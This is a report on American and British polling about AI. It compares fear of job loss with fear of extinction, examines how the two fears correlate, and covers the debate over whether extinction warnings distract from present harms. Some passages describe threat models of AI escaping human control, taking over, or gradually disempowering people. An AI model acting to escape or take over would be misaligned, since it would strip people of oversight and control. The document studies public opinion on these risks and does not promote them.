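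Most pollsters have found this pessimism growing. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, Pew's from 64% in August 2024 to 71%, and Gallup's from 73% in 2025 to 79%. The exception is YouGov (2026), which found in February 2026 that 63% expected fewer jobs, with no significant change since September 2025. YouGov's spring figure was one point higher. These results are compatible if most of the rise happened before September 2025.

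The near tie between the headline figures, 73% concerned about survival and 70% expecting fewer jobs, is misleading because the first measures concern about something that could happen and the second measures what people expect. When both questions ask what people expect, job loss leads by 71% to 27% in polls taken less than a month apart. When both ask about concern, the order can reverse. In June 2025, YouGov found that 43% of adults were concerned about the end of the human race, but only 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

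The last comparison is also flawed, because extinction would happen to everyone, while the job question was only about the respondent. Switching from the country's jobs to the respondent's own changes the answer almost as much as switching from concern to probability.

### The country's jobs and one's own

| Poll | For the country | For oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 30% of workers are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete |
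| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 64% expect fewer jobs | 36% of workers are concerned about losing their job, hours or pay |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 62% expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates | 22% of workers are worried about their current job |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | 58% expect a negative effect on jobs (summer) | 29% of adults are worried about losing their job or hours (spring) |

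People also tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves when the question is not limited to work. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves. A Fox News poll of registered voters found that 56% thought AI would hurt job creation and 21% thought it would help, while 30% thought it would hurt their own lives and 26% thought it would help them.

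Workers' tendency to predict fewer jobs overall but expect to keep their own may partly reflect wishful thinking, but these poll results don't prove it. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and 90% of workers could also be right in predicting that they would keep theirs. To show wishful thinking, a pollster would need to ask workers how likely they are to lose their own job and what share of all jobs they expect to disappear, then compare the average answers.

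In YouGov's spring poll, 64% of adults expected fewer jobs in the country, 41% of workers expected fewer in their own industry, and 36% were concerned for their own job, hours or pay. Most of the drop is between the first two figures. Workers seem to think AI will mostly hit other kinds of work, rather than hit their industry but spare them. They may be poor judges of this, but they know things about their work that a general forecast leaves out.

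Workers' answers about their own jobs vary with the type of work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 32% of white-collar workers were concerned about their own jobs becoming obsolete, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers, though the two groups were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs in general (71% and 73%). The sample had only 800 workers, so a ten-point gap is near the limit of what chance could produce. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect, since 49% of the white-collar workers already used AI at work, compared with 18% of the blue-collar workers.

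The wording of the personal question matters too. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 35% of people who weren't retired were worried about their future career, while 22% of workers were worried about their current job. A cashier who plans to become a graphic designer, for example, may worry about AI replacing designers but not cashiers.

Annenberg's 29% understates the share among workers because it counts everyone, including the 30% who weren't working. Among workers, the share is about 41%, compared with Quinnipiac's 30%. Annenberg mentioned reduced hours, while Quinnipiac asked only about jobs becoming obsolete, so this is another case where a broader danger gets a higher number.

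The same difference may explain why pollsters disagree about the trend. YouGov asks about lost jobs, hours and pay, and between 34% and 36% of workers were concerned in five readings from July 2023 to spring 2026. Concern was lower in its late-2024 survey, when 72% of respondents weren't concerned, according to MarketingProfs, but it has not risen lastingly. On Quinnipiac's narrower question, concern rose from 21% to 30% in a year. Perhaps about a third of workers have expected some kind of damage for most of that time, and more of them now believe they could be replaced. The share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their industry has been more erratic, falling from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 before rising to 41%.

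The gap between personal and national worry also points to a difference between the two fears. A worker can accept that AI will destroy jobs and still feel safe, because the jobs lost may be other people's. Extinction would include everyone, so a person can feel safe from it only by believing that it won't happen, or at least not in their lifetime. This may partly explain why so many people express concern about human survival but so few call extinction likely, though none of the polls tests this explanation.

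### Young adults

Worry about AI has grown fastest among the young. In June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 39% two years earlier (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Over the same period, the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, a bigger rise than in any older group. Gallup found a similar jump among 18-to-29-year-olds, from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026.

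Whether the young are now the most pessimistic about jobs depends on the pollster:

- Quinnipiac found a steep slope, from 81% of Generation Z (born 1997–2008) down to 57% of people born before 1946.
- Pew found almost no difference between adults under 30 (73%), those aged 30–49 (74%) and those aged 50–64 (72%). Only people over 65 stood out, at 63%.
- CBS News (2026) reported the opposite slope from a May poll of 2,064 adults, with younger people somewhat less likely to foresee job cuts.

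CBS News suggested that younger people may be less worried because they are more familiar with AI. Quinnipiac's analysts concluded instead that the people who know AI best are the most pessimistic about work. Samples of young adults are small and the age bands differ between polls, so the safest reading is that young people used to be less worried than the middle-aged and are now about as worried.

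Expecting a bad job market is different from fearing for one's own job. Only 26% of employed Gen Z respondents told Quinnipiac they were concerned about their job becoming obsolete, less than a third of the share who expected fewer jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, people aged 30–49 were the most likely to worry about their own job or hours. Among people who were working, about 48% of 30–49-year-olds were worried, compared with 33% of those under 30. People in their thirties and forties are more likely to already have a career and children to support. Younger workers may worry more about finding a future job than about losing their current one.

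Young adults have mixed views of AI. In a May 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that they were more likely than older adults to worry about AI replacing jobs they depend on, but also more likely to believe that it will create economic gains for everyone.

Fewer polls compare age groups on catastrophe than on job loss. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 21% of adults under 30 picked AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction, and the share fell steadily with age to 11% of people over 65. Young adults rank highest on this measure of catastrophe fear, and in most of the polls they rank at or near the top on fear of job loss. These results don't show that the same young people hold both fears.

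Knowledge of AI, or at least confidence in that knowledge, could explain some of the age gap. In the same poll, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of people over 65. In YouGov's late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it could end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults.

Much of older people's unease about AI in general must come from something other than these two fears. In Pew's June survey, people over 65 were the least likely to expect fewer jobs, but 59% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share of any age group. They were also the least likely to choose AI as a cause of extinction in YouGov's poll. Privacy may be one reason for their unease, since 64% of people over 65 in Annenberg's summer survey expected AI to be bad for privacy, while 50%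 expected it to be bad for jobs.

### People using AI, or AI acting alone

In September, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

This was a forced choice, so the 33% includes only Americans who put autonomous AI first. Someone who is very afraid of both but slightly more afraid of terrorists than of machines would count toward the 52%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is compatible with only a third ranking that worry first.

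Quinnipiac's two options don't separate economic fear from fear of catastrophe. Both can describe a catastrophe, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could kill as many people as an AI system that escapes. But "harm to humanity" is vague, and a respondent who pictures executives firing half the country out of ordinary greed could reasonably say that people are using AI to harm humanity. Some of the 52% may therefore have had job loss in mind rather than weapons.

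Distrust of the people in charge makes that reading more plausible. In the same poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 47% thought in March that AI development was in the hands of people or organisations that didn't represent their interests, up from 37% a year earlier. Someone who thinks this way might blame the same people for both layoffs and catastrophe.

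Many Americans also doubt that AI will become capable enough to be dangerous by itself. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, people compared AI with professionals now and ten years from now, and the answers hardly changed. The share who thought AI better than professionals rose from 34% now to 37% in a decade for creating software, from 12% to 14% for running a business, and from 14% to 22% for driving cars.

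Yet 64% of the people in that survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. They can expect this without believing that AI will do the work better, because an employer may accept a worse chatbot if it costs a tenth as much as a person. People can also misuse AI that isn't superior to humans, although the expert account of AI escaping control depends on AI being superior.

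## One attitude, two attitudes, or a chain from job loss to catastrophe

Researchers who ask the same people about many AI dangers find that those who worry about one usually worry about others. It is much harder to tell whether people think one danger leads to another, because general unease about AI would produce very similar answers.

### Which dangers voters rate alike

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 400 American registered voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks from advanced AI. The voters came from an online research panel. To recruit the experts, the researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. Only 120 took part, so those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed about AI.

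The list covered seven classes of risk: economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each risk was "in the next decade or two", from 0% to 100%, and then its impact on society, from negligible to catastrophic. One economic question was about AI making skills obsolete and causing significant job losses. The existential questions were about AI taking over governments, civilisation collapsing and humanity going extinct.

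Voters and experts both considered the existential risks much less likely than the other risks but much more damaging. Voters generally rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and were more eager to slow AI down. But more than half of each group wanted international bodies and treaties, rather than companies or national governments, to manage the risks.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues then looked for clusters of risks whose ratings rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.5. Some clusters were the same for both voters and experts. Voters who thought an AI takeover of government would be very damaging tended to think the same about the collapse of civilisation (a correlation of 0.74) and about extinction (0.66). The experts' correlations were slightly higher (0.81 and 0.73).

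Voters and experts differed more on likelihood. Voters who expected terrorism or cyberattacks using AI also tended to expect geopolitical trouble, such as a war between the United States and China, and those who expected geopolitical trouble tended to expect catastrophe. Voters' likelihood ratings for a global financial meltdown correlated with their ratings for both misuse and catastrophe. Experts' ratings of these risks were less closely related. The researchers infer that voters link misuse to political and economic risks, and link those in turn to catastrophe.

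This is weak evidence that voters see a chain from economic harm to the end of the world. The economic risk they tied to catastrophe was a meltdown in which automated trading systems crash the stock market. The researchers don't name job loss among the risks that went with catastrophe. The wording of the questions also linked economic harm to catastrophe. The question about AI taking over governments gave extreme poverty as a possible result, and the one about collapse described people losing control of an automated food supply and starving. A voter worried mainly about poverty had good reason to rate both highly.

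The 0.5 threshold is also a problem. With about 400 voters, a true correlation of 0.5 would usually come out between 0.42 and 0.57, and with about 120 experts, between 0.35 and 0.62. So two risks could easily count as a cluster for voters but not for experts, even if both groups thought about them the same way.

Respondents answered more than three years ago, when few people had seen AI do a day's work on its own, so the study is best treated as a first measurement. It also leaves open the simpler explanation that some people drag every slider further to the right than others do.

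### Nearly every worry goes with the others

*Study Report*, by Travis M., published by the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The elimination of jobs ranked fourth, behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Ceding more and more control to AI ranked seventh, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans and gains the power to shape civilisation, ranked 13th.

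All 120 pairs of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. These are nearly the same result, though Travis M. presents them as two separate signs that people have an overall level of concern about AI. If 16 answers all correlate at 0.48, the largest factor has to account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or about 51%, of the variation. The correlation between concern about jobs and concern about superintelligence could be well above or below the average.

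A small experiment in the survey supports the idea of an overall attitude. Half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence included a warning about "the end of all life on earth". Average concern across the 16 items was only 0.14 points higher among people who read the longer descriptions, a difference small enough to be chance. One would expect a larger difference if people were judging each danger on its details, so they seem to have been reporting a general attitude they already held.

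There was one small sign that the two fears have different sources. People who described themselves as more spiritual were slightly more concerned about superintelligence (a correlation of 0.20), while concern about jobs had no notable correlation with any personal trait in the survey.

An earlier survey had a similar result. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 Americans in May 2024 about eight possible outcomes of AI, including robots becoming conscious and a threat to a job they had trained for. The researchers combined the answers into one score, which had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87. Alpha usually falls between 0 and 1 and is higher when people's answers to the questions are more strongly correlated. For eight questions, an alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between pairs of questions.

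Researchers have long combined fear of job loss and fear of machines escaping human control into a single score. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, describe an index that Liang and Lee built from four questions in a survey of American fears, including one about robots replacing workers and one about robots making their own decisions. Kieslich's team objected that the questions covered very different things. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* still combines the two fears, using a three-question scale of AI fear (alpha = 0.77) that includes the statements that AI will destroy humankind and that it will cause many job losses.

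A high alpha doesn't prove that there is only one attitude, because with enough questions, alpha can be very high even when the answers come from several distinct but related attitudes. *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* describes a 21-question anxiety scale whose designers, Wang and Wang, divided it into four parts, one of them about job replacement. The whole scale had an alpha of 0.96.

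Some of what these surveys measure may not be about AI. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) reanalysed answers that 5,255 US adults gave the Pew Research Center in August 2024, grouping people who answered in similar ways rather than grouping the questions. Six questions covered specific concerns, including job loss, biased decisions and misuse of personal information. About 89% of adults belonged to three groups that differed mainly in how worried they were, from "somewhat" to "very" to "extremely" concerned about almost everything. The fourth group had mixed and generally milder views. No group worried only about jobs.

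The more worried groups also saw speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as bigger problems in their communities. Those concerns presumably have nothing to do with AI. Some people see more danger everywhere, and they would worry more about both job loss and extinction without having connected the two. Pew didn't ask about catastrophe in this set of questions, so the study can't show how much of the link between the two fears comes from this general tendency to see danger.

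Temperament may be one source of this general worry. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* reports that people who were less lonely and less neurotic (less prone to anxiety and low mood) tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably.

### Separate fears that still go together

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a set of experiments with American and British participants in 2024. In a factor analysis, existential risks and immediate risks loaded on different factors, which means that answers about existential risks rose and fell mainly with one another, and so did answers about immediate risks. If most people were like Curtis, the warehouse worker with a single picture of "the machines are taking over", questions about jobs and questions about catastrophe should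 instead have measured the same thing.

The "immediate" risks in their research include bias and misinformation as well as job loss, so the result doesn't isolate economic fear. The article also doesn't give the correlation between the two factors, which is needed to judge how separate they are.

This is consistent with the evidence for a single overall attitude, because two attitudes can be distinct and still be closely related, as height and weight are. In the earlier example of six survey questions, correlations of 0.6 within each subject and 0.4 between subjects pointed to two distinct attitudes. But the average correlation among all six questions is 0.48, the same as in the Clearer Thinking survey, and the largest single factor accounts for 57% of the variation. Analysts could correctly report either a dominant general concern or two distinct factors from the same data.

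The link that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found between financial meltdown and catastrophe also fits this. Their method links any two risks that correlate strongly enough, while factor analysis finds the groups that best summarise all the answers. Two risks in different groups can still correlate at 0.5.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) found that fear of losing work to AI and fear of machines rebelling were separate but correlated. Uğur and Dursun, of Sakarya University in Türkiye, asked 1,151 adults to rate 63 statements about AI and technology between July and October 2024. Their factor analysis found nine factors. Six statements about losing work, such as "AI technologies will lead to widespread job losses", formed one factor, and three about machines rebelling, such as "AI may one day act against human control", formed another. The two fears had a correlation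 of 0.42.

This is the most direct published measurement, but it has serious weaknesses. The team recruited people through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so the sample doesn't represent any country and is weak evidence about Americans or Britons. The figures reported for one statistical test would fit a survey of 20 questions, not 63, which makes the exact numbers harder to trust.

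People who tend to agree with whatever they read may also have raised the correlation. Unease about AI correlated at 0.61 with willingness to learn about it, and suspicion that AI secretly monitors society correlated at 0.46 with confidence in using technology. Both pairs are odd, yet both correlations are higher than the one between the two fears. Still, the statements about jobs and revolt did not form one factor, as they should have if people had merged the fears completely. On the evidence so far, most people seem to tell the dangers apart, though worry about one correlates moderately with worry about the other.

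### What a shared cause can explain

A moderate correlation might seem to show that many people see a connection between the dangers. A short calculation shows why it doesn't. Suppose each person has some level of general unease about AI, and that each fear depends partly on this unease and partly on other things:

- fear for jobs = 0.7 × unease + other causes
- fear of catastrophe = 0.7 × unease + other causes

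All the variables have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading, 0.7, is the correlation between unease and each fear. The "other causes" might be a person's occupation in the first line and their taste in films in the second, and they are unrelated to each other and to unease. Because the two fears share only unease, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

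Nobody in this imaginary population thinks that job loss leads to catastrophe. But if the scores follow bell curves, about two-thirds of the people with above-average fear for their jobs also have above-average fear of catastrophe, compared with half if the fears were unrelated. A journalist could easily conclude that fear of job loss was turning into fear of catastrophe.

The same rule shows how strongly unease would have to affect both fears, or both ratings, to produce the correlations in real surveys with no other connection:

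| Answers | Correlation | Loading that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of AI takeover and of collapse, voters (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Lowest correlation counted as a cluster (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Average of 16 concerns (Travis M.) | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Average of eight concerns (Palm and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Job replacement and AI revolt (Uğur and Dursun) | 0.42 | 0.65 |

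Loadings of 0.65 to 0.71 are ordinary for questions about similar subjects, so a shared cause could explain every row in the table except the first. It is a less plausible explanation for the first row's loading of 0.86. Voters who rated takeover and collapse alike probably saw something more specific in common, such as people losing control of AI. But takeover and collapse are both catastrophes, and no study in the table found such a strong link between catastrophe and jobs.

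Researchers can do better by measuring general unease separately and removing its effect. If the two fears correlated at 0.60 and each had a loading of 0.7 on unease, the remaining correlation would be about 0.22, from (0.60 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49). That would be more informative, but it wouldn't prove that people believe job loss leads to catastrophe, because distrust of the executives who run AI companies, for example, could also raise both fears.

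Asking about a middle step doesn't solve the problem either. Expecting mass layoffs might lead people to expect riots, and expecting riots might lead them to expect catastrophe. If each link has a correlation of 0.7 and there is no other path, expectations of layoffs and catastrophe will correlate at 0.49. But the three correlations could be the same among people who have always thought society was about to fall apart, and who expect riots for that reason and separately expect layoffs and catastrophe, without reasoning from one danger to the next.

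People can also believe in a chain that correlations don't reveal. Anjali, the nurse who pictures layoffs leading to riots and then to catastrophe, might put the chance of mass layoffs at 80%, the chance that they cause a civil conflict at 25%, and the chance that such a conflict destroys civilisation at 5%. Multiplied together, these give a 1% chance of collapse by this route. If her brother agrees about the later steps but thinks mass layoffs are only 20% likely, his figure is 0.25%. They differ by 60 percentage points on layoffs but by less than one on collapse. If people like them also differed in their views of other routes to collapse, a survey would find almost no correlation between their estimates for layoffs and for collapse.

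Correlations can therefore help show that people distinguish the two fears, but they are poor evidence about whether people think one danger causes the other.

### From lost work to lost control

Several stories connect job loss to catastrophe. They differ in how job loss contributes to catastrophe and in whether paying displaced workers would remove the danger.

**Unrest.** In the simplest story, which is also Anjali's, layoffs leave millions of people poor and angry, and the conflict that follows becomes uncontrollable. The first half of this story is as old as industrial machinery, and political scientists have studied a milder version of it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reviews research that connects automation in rich democracies with support for right-wing populist parties, even where welfare payments soften the loss.

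Jacobs also reports a survey, supported by Google DeepMind, of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the political system as "rigged". The pattern was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for the money. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that ordinary people connect AI job loss with political breakdown, but a gloomy person might give both answers anyway. Thinking that the system is rigged is very far from expecting a civil war, let alone extinction. People in the published interviews and open answers also stop well short of predicting those outcomes.

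If the anger is mainly about money, an income guarantee should make this route less likely. But in Jacobs's survey, a fifth of workers would stay in their job even if someone guaranteed them up to 120% of their salary to leave it. People who lose work they value might therefore remain angry even if their income is replaced.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a route from job loss to catastrophe in which no machine rebels and perhaps nobody is killed. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Workers can strike, taxpayers fund the state, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work, generates the revenue and provides the security, the people in charge have less reason to care what anyone else wants. Competition makes this hard to stop, since a company that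 keeps humans in its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Eventually even owners and ministers may rely so heavily on systems they can't follow that they can't switch them off, and humans would then have lost control permanently.

Job loss matters here because it takes away people's bargaining power. An income guarantee would help much less than in the story about unrest, because the money would last only as long as those in charge chose to pay it. It isn't obvious that votes would protect people if nobody had anything to withhold. Voting helps pensioners do well in democracies even though they don't work, but they also live among workers and soldiers who expect to become pensioners themselves.

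This is mainly a theory among AI safety researchers, though parts of it seem to worry the public too. In the Clearer Thinking survey, concentration of power came fifth and ceding control to AI came seventh, both well ahead of superintelligence. The longer description of concentrated power linked it to work, describing a few companies whose AI does much of society's labour and who use it to reshape society as they choose. But Travis M. supplied that description, and participants only rated how much it concerned them. In interviews, the nearest example is the Budapest student who thought of *WALL-E*, but she described people losing their purpose rather than their power.

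**Accumulated damage.** In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a broader way to think about these stories by distinguishing decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, typically a superintelligent AI escaping control and taking over. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, layoffs might cut a country's tax revenue while fake videos destroy trust in its news and cyberattacks damage its power grid. The government might then be unable to cope with a pandemic or war.

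In a decisive catastrophe, job loss is irrelevant, or at most a sign that AI is becoming very capable. In an accumulative one, job loss is part of the damage, though it needn't cause the collapse by itself. Protecting workers would help prevent that collapse, as would protecting elections or power stations. Someone who expects an accumulative catastrophe has no reason to choose between worrying about today's harms and worrying about humanity's survival.

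The answers from voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues fit this picture fairly well, since voters who rated one of misuse, international conflict, financial meltdown or catastrophe as likely tended to rate the others as likely too. But a general unease about AI would produce the same pattern, and nobody asked them whether one of these events would cause another. Ordinary poll questions could also miss people who hold the accumulative view. Someone who expects AI to wear society down over decades might call extinction by AI unlikely because she doesn't imagine a machine killing everyone, and a pollster would then count her as not expecting a catastrophe.

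## Whether one fear crowds out or feeds the other

Correlations describe people at a single moment, so they can't show how reading that AI could end humanity affects a warehouse worker's concern about his job. He might stop thinking about his job for a while, or everything about AI might seem worse to him, including the threat to his job. Some critics of AI companies are convinced that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Experiments so far have found little distraction and a few small signs of the opposite. But they tested people who had just read a few headlines, which is easier to study than how the warnings affect what newspapers cover and what governments work on.

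### The distraction hypothesis, step by step

The distraction hypothesis became popular in 2023, the year AI scientists signed the statement on extinction. A *Nature* editorial that year, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made two arguments for it. The first is that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating tech companies. The second is that this idea lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

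In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender describe management software that cheats staff of wages, contractors who label traumatic material for low pay, and companies that lay people off and then rehire them for less to correct the AI's output. In their view, AI companies use talk of extinction to direct regulators toward imaginary dangers instead of these harms. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

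In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out two premises behind the argument that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI causes today. The first is that such talk has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for tech executives who want to regulate themselves, a public debate that companies steer toward future risks, and laws aimed at future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from today's harms.

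Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives who lobby for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that attention to one risk doesn't always take attention from another, and that fear of extinction gives people one more reason to regulate AI now. Their assessment is not neutral, because one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

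None of the four effects is about what ordinary people worry about. For warnings about extinction to distract the public from job loss, several other things would have to be true:

1. The warnings make people more afraid of catastrophe, or at least make them think about it more.
2. People have a limited amount of worry or attention to give.
3. What they give to catastrophe comes out of their concern about jobs, rather than out of their interest in football or foreign wars.
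4. With less public concern about jobs, companies and politicians do less to protect workers.

Even then, "distraction" would be the right word only if job loss deserved the attention more. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be for people to take it seriously. He suggests a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI of about one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Moving some attention from wage theft to extinction would be sensible if that estimate is even roughly right. Hanna and Bender believe the danger is a fantasy, in which case any attention it gets is wasted. The two sides could therefore agree about what the public worries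 about and still disagree about whether anyone had been distracted.

The usual reply to the distraction hypothesis is that people should worry about both. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) trace present harms and the risk of extinction to the same causes. One is that developers can't reliably make AI systems behave as intended. For example, a health system's software was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it discriminated against Black patients because it used past spending to measure need. Another is that competition and weak accountability push organisations to use AI before it is safe. Brauner and Chan, who helped organise the extinction statement, therefore recommend the same remedies for both, including independent audits, public oversight of computing power and human control of critical decisions.

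This reply works better for discrimination than for job loss. If software does a bookkeeper's work exactly as intended, it will pass an audit and she will still lose her job. Job loss fits the point about competition much better, because rival firms are under pressure to replace expensive workers. Brauner and Chan expect that the same pressure will give AI increasing control over production, management and the military. So someone who fears for jobs and someone who fears extinction may both want to slow the competition, but they won't necessarily want the same safety tests.

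### Limited worry and limited attention

In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have only a "finite pool of worry" to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, as Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues recount in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021).

Climate researchers took up the idea. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), Weber warned campaigners that raising concern about global warming could reduce concern about other risks. She thought this mattered because people who aren't alarmed by a danger don't take precautions against it. Research after the 2008 recession seemed to support her, since economic trouble appeared to displace concern about the climate. For some people, this took the form of doubting that climate change was real or serious.

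The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test because it gave so many people something new to worry about. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into a fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for them and their families, the average fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

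But people did talk about the climate less. The share of UK tweets with a known location that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Tweets about COVID-19 can't have caused this just by adding to the total, because only about 1.5% of tweets mentioned the virus. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention rather than of worry.

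*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts the finite pool hypothesis with the "affect generalization" hypothesis, which holds that worry about one threat spreads and makes others seem worse.

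Worry probably spreads more easily between two dangers from the same technology than between a virus and the climate. Someone like Curtis, who thinks of robots on his shift and robots in films as parts of one takeover, would struggle to fear one more without also fearing the other more. But two AI dangers are also more likely to compete for the same newspaper space or parliamentary committee time.

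Evensen and colleagues suggest that worry about climate change persisted through the pandemic because it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Fear of machines taking jobs is centuries old, while many people only recently encountered the idea of extinction by AI outside films. If established worries are harder to displace, a wave of layoffs could displace worry about extinction more easily than a warning about extinction could displace worry about jobs. This is a guess, and it is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

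### Three experiments with headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis in three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All 10,800 participants came from Prolific, and nobody took part twice. The researchers balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, but the samples may not be representative in other ways.

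The researchers randomly assigned people to groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across subjects.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that people might be confusing how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

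The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. The P value in brackets is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if no headline had any effect, three or four results would probably have fallen below 0.05 by luck. The P values in the table are therefore adjusted upwards to allow for the number of tests.

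| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
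| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, although the evidence is weaker on the ten-point scale. Six of the seven results in the last four rows are positive, whereas most should be negative if thinking about catastrophe had distracted people from immediate harms.

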